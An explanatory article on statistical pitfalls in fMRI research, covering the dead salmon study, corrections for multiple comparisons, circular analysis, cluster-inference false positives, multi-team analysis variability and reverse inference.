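The expected response rises when photographs appear and falls during rest, with the delay typical of blood flow. A voxel with *b* well above zero gave a stronger signal during the photographs. To judge how far above zero was enough, the researchers divided *b* by its standard error, which gives a number called *t*. They then found the *p*-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a *t* at least that large. They set the threshold at a *t* of 3.15, which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.001, and required at least three adjoining voxels to pass it.

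In the salmon scan, 16 of the 8,064 voxels searched were significant. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay in the brain cavity, and a smaller one lay in the spinal column. Bennett first saw this in 2008, while helping a co-author, George Wolford, prepare a talk on false positives. In a blog post quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, Bennett recalls expecting some false positives in the image, but being surprised that three of them sat together on the midline of the fish's brain, where they looked like a real finding.

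The researchers repeated the test with two standard corrections for the number of voxels, each set to an error rate of 5%. No voxel passed either correction, even when they raised the permitted rate to 25%.

### Why thousands of tests find something

The more tests researchers run, the more of them pass a fixed threshold by chance. This is the multiple comparisons problem. When nothing is happening, a threshold of 0.001 lets through one voxel in a thousand on average, so in the salmon the expected number of false positives was

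8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

To find the probability of at least one, it is easiest to start from the probability of none. Each voxel fails to pass with probability 0.999. If the tests were independent, all 8,064 would fail with probability 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or about 0.0003, which leaves

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 0.9997

as the probability that at least one passes. Human scans are larger. The paper puts a typical image volume at 130,000 voxels, of which about 60,000 cover the brain, so the same threshold would yield about 60 false positives in the brain alone.

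The salmon had 16 false positives, twice the expected 8. If the tests had been independent, a count that high would turn up less than 1% of the time. But they weren't independent, because the researchers had smoothed the image, as most laboratories do, by blending each voxel with others a few millimetres away. Smoothing makes false positives come in clumps, so one scan may have none and another twice the average, although the average over many scans stays the same. The researchers also did not correct for the similarity between successive measurements of the same voxel. Leaving this uncorrected can make *p*-values too small, which may explain some of the 16 false positives.

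Clumping also weakens the rule that several adjoining voxels must pass together. Smoothed noise forms clusters too, whereas laboratories relied on such rules because they expected only real activity to do so. The right minimum size also varies between datasets. In *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009) mention one team that needed clusters of 10 voxels to keep the probability of any false positive at 5%, and another that needed 81 when it used the same software on its own data.

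### Corrections for the number of tests

A correction limits false positives across the whole set of tests. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the set. Others limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to control the family-wise error rate. Suppose a researcher runs *m* tests and accepts any result with a *p*-value below *t*. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

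family-wise error rate ≤ *m* × *t*

To keep the rate at or below 0.05, the researcher sets *t* to 0.05/*m*. For the salmon this is 0.05/8,064, or about 0.0000062, roughly 160 times stricter than 0.001. The derivation doesn't require the tests to be independent. But when neighbouring voxels resemble each other, the true error rate falls well below *m* × *t*, so the threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

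Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995. Genovese, Lazar and Nichols applied it to brain imaging in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate*, because corrections like Bonferroni's tended to miss too many real effects. The procedure compares the number of results that pass with the number expected to pass by chance. If a researcher runs *m* tests and accepts every *p*-value up to *t*, at most about *m* × *t* results will pass by chance. If *k* results pass in total, the false share is therefore at most about *m* × *t*/*k*. To keep this share below a chosen level *q*, the researcher must keep *t* below *q* × *k*/*m*.

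The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th one with a limit of *q* × *k*/*m*. The largest *p*-value at or below its limit is declared positive, along with all the smaller ones. Here is an invented example with ten tests and *q* = 0.05.

| Rank *k* | *p*-value | Limit (0.05 × *k*/10) | Within its limit? | Declared positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
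| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

The third result counts as positive even though it exceeds its own limit. If the researcher accepts every p-value up to 0.019, four results pass, and chance alone would produce an average of about 0.19 positive results, which is just under 5% of four. Six results would have passed an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, and only one would have passed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005.

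The same comparison explains why the salmon's voxels did not survive the correction. Sixteen passed at 0.001, and about eight would be expected by chance, so the estimated false share was about half, twice the relaxed limit of 25%. More generally, every positive result in a dead fish is false, so any scan with positive results has a false share of 100%. To keep the average share at or below 5%, the procedure must find nothing in at least 95% of such scans. When there are no real effects, controlling the false discovery rate is therefore as strict as controlling the family-wise error rate.

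To control the family-wise error rate, Bennett and colleagues used random field theory, which accounts for the image's smoothness. MRC CBU's *Thresholding with Random Field Theory*, a tutorial from a brain research unit in Cambridge, explains it with a square image of 16,384 random numbers. If the numbers are independent, the Bonferroni threshold is 4.52 standard deviations above the average. If the numbers in each block of 8 by 8 pixels are replaced with one shared value, the image still has 16,384 pixels but only 256 independent numbers, so a threshold of 3.55 is enough.

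Real smoothing blends pixels gradually, so there are no separate blocks to count. Random field theory instead predicts how many separate blobs of noise will rise above a given height. The software first estimates the distance over which neighbouring values resemble each other, then divides the size of the image by the size of a patch that wide. In the tutorial's smoothed image this again gives 256 patches. The theory predicts 2.8 blobs above a height of 2.75 and 0.3 above 3.5, and the actual image had two and one. At a height of 4.06 the expected number is 0.05. An expected number that small nearly equals the probability of seeing any blob at all, so a threshold of 4.06 keeps the family-wise error rate at about 5%. The corresponding *p*-value cutoff is about eight times larger than the one for Bonferroni's threshold of 4.52.

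The gain depends on the assumptions behind the prediction. The tutorial also analyses one real brain scan with two versions of the same software. The strongest peak had a corrected *p*-value of 0.068 in the older version and 0.28 in the newer one, mainly because the newer version accounted for how little data there was to estimate the noise.

### What one fish can establish

Bennett and colleagues concluded only that noise can produce false results when researchers do not control for the number of tests. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* reports that a few bloggers believed the fish was deep in thought or that the scanner had captured its soul. Others later used the study as proof that fMRI is worthless, but the corrected analyses gave the right answer from the same scanner and data. Every major fMRI software package already included such corrections, and the salmon paper urges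 researchers to use them.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge in their 2009 commentary that the result came from a single subject. Most fMRI studies combine many people, and a chance cluster in one person is unlikely to recur in the same place in the others. But averaging does not remove the problem, because researchers then test every voxel of the combined image. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* calculates that 100,000 such tests at a threshold of 0.05 would produce 5,000 false positives if there were no real effects.

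One scan also cannot show that a correction achieves its intended false positive rate. A procedure that is supposed to give a false positive in 5% of scans with no real signal might give one in 30%, and a single scan of a dead salmon would still usually show none. Checking the rate takes many such scans. These corrections also don't help with circular selection, in which researchers choose voxels because they show a strong effect and then measure the effect in the same data.

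### How many studies went uncorrected

Many laboratories were already correcting for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 had made this correction.

| Journal | Corrected studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroImage* | 193 of 260 | 74% |
| *Human Brain Mapping* | 43 of 57 | 75% |
| *Cerebral Cortex* | 54 of 80 | 68% |
| *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* | 42 of 68 | 62% |
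| *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* | 15 of 25 | 60% |

In total, 347 of the 490 studies used a correction and 143 (29%) did not. Correction was much less common in conference presentations. At one poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had corrected their results. The paper also criticizes some researchers for correcting certain comparisons and not others, depending on how the results came out.

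The salmon study won a 2012 Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. *Psychology Professor Wolford wins quirky 'Ig Nobel Prize'* (Moley, 2012) quotes Wolford as saying, "I think we shamed people into being more careful." Scientific American's 2012 article attributes to the salmon researchers an often repeated figure, that the share of uncorrected studies had fallen from between 25% and 40% to 10% by the time of the prize. Røislien's *Statistics lessons from a salmon* takes the figure from that article but warns that the fall could be a coincidence, and Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025) reprints Røislien's passage. The starting range matches the researchers' 2008 survey, but the Scientific American article names no survey for the 10%.

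The best evidence that uncorrected statistics later became less common comes from *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018). Yeung examined 388 studies, published in 2017, of people doing a task in the scanner, and 17 of them (4.4%) reported uncorrected statistics. Yeung classified each study by the strictest threshold in its main analyses, so a study counted as corrected could also contain uncorrected results.

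Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the surveys covered different kinds of studies. Yeung lists one that found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012. Another survey, of 814 studies from leading journals in 2010 and 2011, found none in 6%. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* covered the same two years and found none in 19% of 100 clinical studies, about three times the rate. Of the 81 studies that reported a correction, 13 did not specify which one. Uncorrected studies probably did become rarer, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much, or how much the salmon contributed. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* had already told researchers in 2008, a year before the poster, to account for the number of tests and to label uncorrected results clearly.

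### The cost in missed findings

A stricter threshold also removes real effects. Lieberman and Cunningham (2009), in *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, argued that the field had become so concerned with false positives that it was neglecting this problem. Under strict thresholds, large effects are easier to detect than small ones, which biases findings toward vision and movement and away from more complex thought and emotion. Real effects also go unreported, so later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, can't include them. Lieberman and Cunningham proposed an uncorrected threshold of 0.005 with a minimum cluster of 10 voxels. In their simulations, this gave a reasonable balance between the two kinds of error. They expected later studies and meta-analyses to weed out the false positives.

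They described the stricter thresholds as an attempt to reduce false alarms to the level that behavioural research traditionally allows. That level is less strict than it may sound. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* found that only 24% of articles with *p*-values reported a corrected threshold, although most ran more than one test. But behavioural studies rarely run thousands of tests, as brain-scan analyses do, so leaving the threshold uncorrected produces more false alarms in brain scans.

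Bennett, Wolford and Miller used a simulation to respond to concerns that correcting for many tests reduces power, the probability of detecting a real effect. They made an image of 10,000 pixels with a real signal in a quarter of it and noise throughout. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 detected 80% of the signal, but about 375 of the 7,500 empty pixels would pass that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction produced no false positives but detected 16% of the signal. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% detected 54% of the signal, and 4.9% of the positive results were false.

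So even the gentler correction missed about a third of what the uncorrected test had found. It would probably miss a larger share if the signal occupied much less than a quarter of the image, because fewer results would pass and the limit on *p* would tighten. Bennett, Wolford and Miller answer that researchers can choose a more lenient rate, such as a false discovery rate of 10%, or publish the uncorrected map beside the corrected one. Above all, they insist that readers should know how many false positives to expect. Readers cannot know this from an uncorrected threshold, because the number depends on how many voxels the image has and how smooth it is.

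They also doubt that false positives disappear with time, since journals seldom publish failures to find an effect. Their example is a study Miller did as a graduate student, comparing brain activity during true and false memories. It found two small clusters, in the frontal and parietal cortex. Another team asked the same question with a different type of scanner and found different regions, in and around the temporal lobe. Miller's clusters did not survive correction, and the study was never published. The other team published its uncorrected results in a major journal. Later studies reported other patterns, nearly all of them uncorrected and difficult to replicate. People who read only the journals never learned of Miller's conflicting result, though that doesn't prove the published one was false.

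Meta-analysis may also filter out fewer false positives than Lieberman and Cunningham hoped. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) cites a survey of one common type of brain-imaging meta-analysis, which found that only 30% included the recommended minimum of 17 experiments. With so few experiments, a few false positives can sway the result. Researchers also choose which regions to examine based on earlier findings, so one false positive can affect which regions they study next.

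Yeung also looked at how researchers had used the proposed threshold. Of 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 that cited Lieberman and Cunningham, 108 did so to justify an uncorrected threshold combined with a cluster size. Only 30 of these used a combination they had recommended. The right combination depends on the voxel size and the amount of smoothing, and none of the 108 articles matched the original simulation on threshold, voxel size and smoothing together, so the simulation, even if sound, did not support their thresholds. Some researchers had calculated a cluster size for their own data, but most of the articles that departed from the recommended values gave no reason.

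## False positives that survived the correction

Researchers who correct for the number of tests can still publish false findings. The correction limits how often noise passes the threshold, but it achieves the intended error rate only if its assumptions about the noise are true. It also doesn't make the measured size of an effect accurate or account for other analyses the researchers could reasonably have run on the same scans.

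### Correlations higher than the measurements allow

To study how people differ in emotion and personality, researchers often scan each person, measure a trait with a questionnaire, and correlate the scores with activity in some part of the brain. Vul, Harris and colleagues noticed that many of these correlations were implausibly high (*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, 2009). A study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a visual area to angry speech.

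Such correlations have a ceiling because both measurements are noisy. The reliability of a measure is, roughly, how well its results agree when researchers repeat it on the same people, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *A* × reliability of *B*)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales seldom have a reliability above 0.8, and voxel activity seldom above 0.7. Even if a trait and a brain region were perfectly correlated, the expected measured correlation would be no higher than √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. One small study might exceed this limit by luck, but Vul and colleagues collected 274 significant correlations from 55 articles, and many were above it.

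The articles rarely explained how the researchers had arrived at these numbers, so Vul and colleagues emailed them and got details for 53 articles. In 28 of them, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. This is circular analysis, which Vul and colleagues call the non-independence error. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 articles.

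### How selection turns noise into a strong result

Vul and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with ten people and 10,000 voxels, in which both the trait scores and the voxel activity were random numbers. They kept every voxel whose activity correlated positively with the trait scores at *p* < 0.01.

On average, 1% of the voxels, or 100, pass by chance. With only ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.72 to pass a one-sided test at this level, and the correlations that pass average about 0.78. If the researcher averages the activity of the 100 voxels first and then correlates that average with the trait, the correlation is above 0.99, and a scatterplot would show ten points almost on a straight line. Averaging cancels most of the noise unrelated to the trait and leaves the variation that tracks the trait, which the voxels share because the researcher selected them for it.

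Suppose the researcher scans the same ten people again and looks at the same 100 voxels. The new noise is independent of the old noise, so each voxel is as likely to have a negative correlation as a positive one. The average correlation would be close to zero, and only about one of the 100 voxels would pass the threshold again.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false positives but makes the survivors look stronger. At 0.001, only about ten noise voxels would pass, each with a correlation above roughly 0.85. Real effects are also overstated, because voxels are more likely to pass when noise happens to push their correlation up.

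Circular selection can also make groups look different. Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy in which researchers picked one brain region, the insula, for its correlation with jealousy in men and a second region for its correlation in women. Activity in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), and the second region showed the reverse. Selection had inflated only one correlation in each pair, so random data could have produced the same contrast.

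Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, found the same error well beyond personality research. Of the 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since many did not depend on the circular result and the distortion may often have been small.

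Their own demonstration used decoding. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the object's category and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

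Separating the training and test runs had not helped, because the researchers had already used both to choose the voxels. Once they chose voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, task accuracy also fell to chance, while category accuracy fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore produced one true finding and one false one, and its results gave no way to tell which was which.

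A second demonstration included a proper correction for multiple tests. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They searched for voxels with more activity in A than in D, and the corrected search found the region. But when they compared A with B in the selected voxels, A came out significantly higher in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test would have given about five. This happened because, at the edges of the region, the search was more likely to select voxels in which noise had raised the response to A.

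### The replies from the criticised researchers

Lieberman, a co-author of the social rejection study, replied with Berkman and Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). (The critics' paper had first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".) The three argued that searching the whole brain for voxels that correlate with a trait is a valid single-step procedure, and that the survey had asked only how researchers plotted their data afterwards. In a commentary on the critics' paper, Nichols and Poline (2009) called its argument overstated and considered its sound points, such as the need to account for multiple tests, already familiar.

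This is a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists, as long as the threshold accounts for the number of voxels. But the defence doesn't cover the size of the correlation, which Vul and colleagues thought was the main reason people were interested in these studies. A correlation of 0.96 means activity in one small region accounts for 92% of the variation in people's proneness to anxiety. A correlation of 0.1 would account for 1%, and might arise merely because anxious people drink more coffee, which affects the fMRI signal.

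Vul and colleagues also suspected that some thresholds were too lenient. The social rejection study had used a threshold of 0.005 with clusters of at least 10 voxels, the combination that Lieberman and Cunningham recommended in 2009. Its stated chance of a false positive was less than one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise with the same settings, nearly every simulated scan contained a cluster that passed. They suspected that the one-in-a-million figure came from a table meant for a single flat slice of the brain. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, the critics' rejoinder treats this as a separate mistake, more damaging than circular selection but known at the time in only two papers.

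Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The noise example supports this view. With 100 people instead of ten, a correlation of only about 0.23 would pass the same threshold of 0.01, so voxels selected from noise would show much weaker correlations. Larger samples only reduce the inflation, however. Estimating the correlation from independent data removes it even in a small sample, though the estimate will then be imprecise.

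Five researchers with different positions in the dispute, including Kriegeskorte, Nichols and Vul, later answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. All five agreed that circular analysis was a problem in neuroscience. Nichols thought it caused few false positives but often exaggerated effect sizes. Vul considered the exaggerated sizes meaningless, but Martin Lindquist, a statistician, thought they could still be informative when the true effect was large.

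### Separate data for selection and measurement

The solution is to choose the voxels with one set of data and measure the effect with another. Vul and colleagues suggest using half of each person's scanning runs for each step. This makes each person's measurement noisier by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two), but the number of people stays the same. The second half also needs only one test, so it doesn't need a severe correction.

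Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher sets aside a small part, selects voxels with the rest, measures the effect in the part set aside, and repeats this with a different part each time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher has to redo the selection from scratch in every round. Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing a region by anatomy alone.

Selecting voxels with one comparison and testing them with another can bias the result even when the two comparisons look unrelated. For example, a study might select voxels with a high combined response to conditions A and B, then test whether the responses to A and B differ. If the study has fewer trials of B, its estimate of the response to B is noisier. Selection will then favour voxels in which noise has raised that estimate, which biases the test towards B.

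In the joint questionnaire, Nichols raised another problem with splitting the runs, which is that both halves come from the same people. Suppose that a voxel responds more strongly in certain people for reasons unrelated to anxiety, and that those people happen to be the anxious ones in a sample of 13. The correlation will appear in both halves and disappear in a new sample. Scanning the same people again therefore guards against scanner noise, but testing a claim about people in general requires new people. Nichols doubted that researchers could always run double experiments, because "life is too short and research budgets too limited."

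### Standard software tested on people at rest

Public collections of brain scans later let researchers check the corrections' actual error rates, which the single salmon scan could not reveal. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) used scans of 396 healthy people resting in the scanner with no task. The researchers invented the timing of a task, such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest, and analysed the scans as if the people had done it.

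Any response to the imaginary task, or any difference between two groups drawn at random from the same healthy people, would be a false positive. Eklund and colleagues tried four invented timings, different amounts of smoothing, and samples of 20 or 40 people. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings in the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. The share of analyses with at least one significant result was the actual family-wise error rate, which should have been 5%.

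Most of these false positives came from tests on clusters. The software first marks every voxel that passes an initial threshold, such as p < 0.01. It then calculates the size that a cluster of marked voxels would reach through noise alone in only 5% of studies. Parametric methods make this calculation from a mathematical model of the noise.

| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive |
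|---|---|
| Single voxels, parametric correction | About 5% or fewer |
| Clusters, initial threshold 0.001, parametric correction | Usually more than 5% |
| Clusters, initial threshold 0.01, parametric correction | Up to 60% |
| Clusters of 10 voxels at a threshold of 0.001, without a calculated cluster size | 50% to 90% |
| Permutation test, comparing two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | About 5% in 60% of cases |

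One option in FSL gave much lower error rates than the other parametric methods. The final version of the study, *Cluster failure* (2016), covered 3 million analyses, and the highest error rate rose to 70% (Discover, 2016).

The main cause was the parametric methods' assumption that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, which soon drops almost to zero. In the real scans, distant voxels were more correlated than this, so noise formed large clusters more often than it would have under that assumption. A lenient initial threshold produces larger clusters, which is probably why the error was so much worse at 0.01 than at 0.001.

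The methods also assumed that the image is equally smooth throughout the brain. It was smoother in some places, and false clusters were more common there, especially in the posterior cingulate cortex. A researcher who kept finding activity in that region might have taken the repetition as confirmation. AFNI also had a programming error, unnoticed for 15 years, that made its estimates of chance clusters too low. Eklund and colleagues found the error, and AFNI's developers corrected it in May 2015.

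### The case for permutation tests

A permutation test uses the data, rather than a model of the noise, to estimate how large the largest cluster tends to be by chance. Suppose a researcher compares ten patients with ten healthy people. If the groups don't really differ, their labels are interchangeable. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole comparison, and records the size of the largest cluster anywhere in the brain. After several thousand shuffles, the researcher accepts a cluster in the original comparison only if it is larger than 95% of the recorded sizes. Every shuffle uses the real images, with their actual smoothness, so the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of that smoothness.

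The choice of test can change the conclusion of a real study. Eklund and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on words and objects. The parametric method gave one cluster a corrected *p*-value of 0.018, while the permutation test gave it 0.249, far from significant.

Permutation tests have assumptions too. When there is only one group, there are no labels to shuffle, so the test reverses the sign of some people's results instead. This is valid only if noise is equally likely to push a result up or down. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) traced many of the remaining errors to bodily noise, including a signal from the large vein along the top of the brain that appeared in the same place in many people. The signal cancelled out when two groups were compared, but it could produce a false positive in a test of a single group. The permutation test's false positive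 rate reached the correct 5% once the researchers cleaned the scans with software trained to recognise such noise and tested for decreases as well as increases. The parametric test they tried on the cleaned scans still gave too many false positives.

Some critics doubted that resting scans are a fair test. People's minds are active while they rest, and everyone in a group had the same invented task timing, so a shared reaction to the start of the scan might have looked like a response to the task. The 2018 paper addressed this with a new design that put two imaginary tasks in a different random order for each person, but the error rates did not fall. In a commentary on the original study, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) objected that the results of parametric methods also depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software converts the scans, which the study had not varied. Voxel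 size may change the error rate for a particular laboratory, but a correction that works only at certain voxel sizes would also need checking before anyone relied on it.

### How many papers were affected

The 2016 paper originally implied that its findings put some 40,000 fMRI studies in doubt, and news reports repeated the number. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols expresses regret for it. The 40,000 was an estimate of all fMRI publications, many of which had not used the faulty method. Nichols made a rough calculation of those that had:

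40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The estimate is the product of four factors: the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of corrected studies that tested clusters, and the share of cluster studies with an initial threshold of 0.01 or looser. The journal at first refused to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation, not fact, but later agreed. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues revised the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers.

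Not all of these papers are wrong. A very large cluster with a tiny *p*-value would probably survive a better test, but one that barely passed might not. Few laboratories had shared their full results, so nobody can recheck most of the papers. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction at all, which was a larger problem than the faulty method.

### One dataset and seventy teams

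Even with valid tests, researchers must decide how to align the images, how much to smooth them, how to model the task and where to draw the boundary of a brain region. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much these decisions affect the results. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people, who had each done one of two versions of a task about risky decisions (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). Every team tested the same nine hypotheses, each a yes-or-no question about whether a named region showed significant activity related to some feature of the task, such as the size of a possible loss.

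No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others, all about the amygdala, only 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible on a yes-or-no question is half.

The teams also submitted their unthresholded maps, which give the strength of the statistical evidence at every voxel before any significance threshold is applied. Many of these maps were highly correlated, even between teams that had reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement therefore arose in the last steps, when each team chose a threshold and a correction and decided which voxels belonged to the region. Teams whose images were smoother reported more positive results, and so did teams that used parametric corrections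 instead of permutation tests.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also set up prediction markets, one for members of the teams and one for other researchers, in which participants traded on the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis. Both groups expected too many significant results, even though the team members had worked with the data themselves. This suggests that researchers in the field tend to overestimate how likely another analyst is to reach a positive finding.

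Nobody knows the true answers to the nine questions, so we can't tell whether the teams that said yes had false positives or the teams that said no missed real effects. The study does show that readers of a single published analysis may not see how much its conclusion depends on the analyst. A correction for multiple tests covers the voxels in the analysis a team ran, but not the other analyses it might have run. If a team tries several analyses and reports only the one that found an effect, its false positive rate is higher than 5%, even if each test is valid. Committing to an analysis in advance prevents this, but readers still see only one of many defensible answers.

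Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers share their unthresholded maps and report several analyses of the same data. When they combined the teams' maps statistically, they found significant activity in regions where the evidence agreed, even though the teams' yes-or-no answers conflicted. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, have since released the results of 24 typical analyses of 1,080 people so that others can investigate why analyses differ, which they say is still an open question. But combining analyses doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. Before 2015, a researcher could have run the same cluster test in SPM, FSL and AFNI, found the same false cluster each time, and counted it as three confirmations.

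## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region

Even when activity in a brain region is real and every analyst finds it, researchers still have to work out what it means. Many rely on earlier studies of the region. If it was active when people felt fear, they conclude that a new experiment that activates it also frightened people. Inferring a mental process from activity in a region linked to it is called reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of such reasoning in fMRI articles and calculated how much evidence an active region provides for a mental process.

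### The argument and its gap

Poldrack breaks the reasoning into three steps:

1. In this study, region *Z* was active during a certain task.
2. In other studies, region *Z* was active when people were thought to be using mental process *X*.
3. Therefore people used process *X* during this task.

Activity in region *Z* doesn't prove that people were using process *X*, because other processes may also activate the region. Logicians call this mistaken inference affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since a cleaning truck may have passed. The argument would be valid if region *Z* were active only when people were using process *X*. Someone who reads a feature's label as a language model's reason for an answer needs a similar assumption.

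Sometimes a study's main conclusion depends on this step. In one of Poldrack's examples, people playing a game with money could punish players who had cheated. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when they imposed an effective punishment, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheaters is rewarding. In another, the striatum of rats was more active when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". But the striatum also helps control movement, so its activity alone can't show that reward caused the difference. More often, researchers use reverse inference informally, to explain activity they hadn't predicted. Poldrack found it in nearly every neuroimaging paper, including his own.

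The best-known public example is *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, a September 2011 New York Times article in which the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom argued that "love" described people's devotion to their phones better than "addiction". According to a passage quoted in Yarkoni's *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 heard and saw a ringing, vibrating iPhone while in an fMRI scanner. Lindstrom reported activity in the insular cortex, or insula, which he linked to love and compassion.

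The newspaper later published a reply from 45 neuroscientists, according to Scientific American's *Suspect Science*. The full text, posted by Poldrack (2011) as *NYT Letter to the Editor*, says that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. In studies of decision making, its activity accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones. The same scans could therefore have supported a headline about disgust or anxiety.

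### How much an active region changes the odds

A logically invalid inference can still provide some evidence. A wet street, for example, makes it more likely that it has rained. Poldrack measured the strength of the evidence from an active region using Bayes' rule, which describes how new information should change a probability.

Let *P*(*X*) be the prior, the probability that people are using process *X* before anyone looks at the scan. The region can be active with the process or without it. The probability that both the process and the activity occur is *P*(*Z* | *X*) × *P*(*X*), where *P*(*Z* | *X*) is how often the process activates the region. The probability of activity without the process is *P*(*Z* | not *X*) × *P*(not *X*). Once the region is known to be active, the probability of the process is its share of these two possibilities:

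*P*(*X* | *Z*) = *P*(*Z* | *X*) *P*(*X*) / ( *P*(*Z* | *X*) *P*(*X*) + *P*(*Z* | not *X*) *P*(not *X*) )

This result is the posterior probability. Dividing it by the matching expression for "not *X*" removes the long denominator and leaves a simpler rule about odds:

*P*(*X* | *Z*) / *P*(not *X* | *Z*) = ( *P*(*X*) / *P*(not *X*) ) × ( *P*(*Z* | *X*) / *P*(*Z* | not *X*) )

The last ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Here it measures selectivity, or how much more often the region is active with the process than without it. Even if the process always activates the region, the Bayes factor is only 1 if the region is also always active without the process.

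Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that researchers have long linked to language. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that then contained 3,222 experimental comparisons. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the region and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

| Type of comparison | Active | Not active | Total | Share active |
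|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 869 | 19.1% |
| Other | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 0.191/0.085, or about 2.3. If a researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that language is involved, the odds rise from 1 to 2.3, which is a probability of 0.69. If the researcher starts at 0.1, the odds rise from 1/9 to about 1/4, which is a probability of 0.20. Getting from 0.1 to 0.9 would require a Bayes factor of 81. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

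The low prior is the more realistic case. Researchers usually turn to reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process, so they have little other reason to expect it. With a task designed to engage language, for example, they would hardly need a scan to infer that people were using language.

Of the 365 comparisons that activated the region, 45% involved language, but that share depends on how many language studies are in the database. If there were twice as many and they activated the region at the same rate, the share would rise to 63%, while the Bayes factor would still be 2.3.

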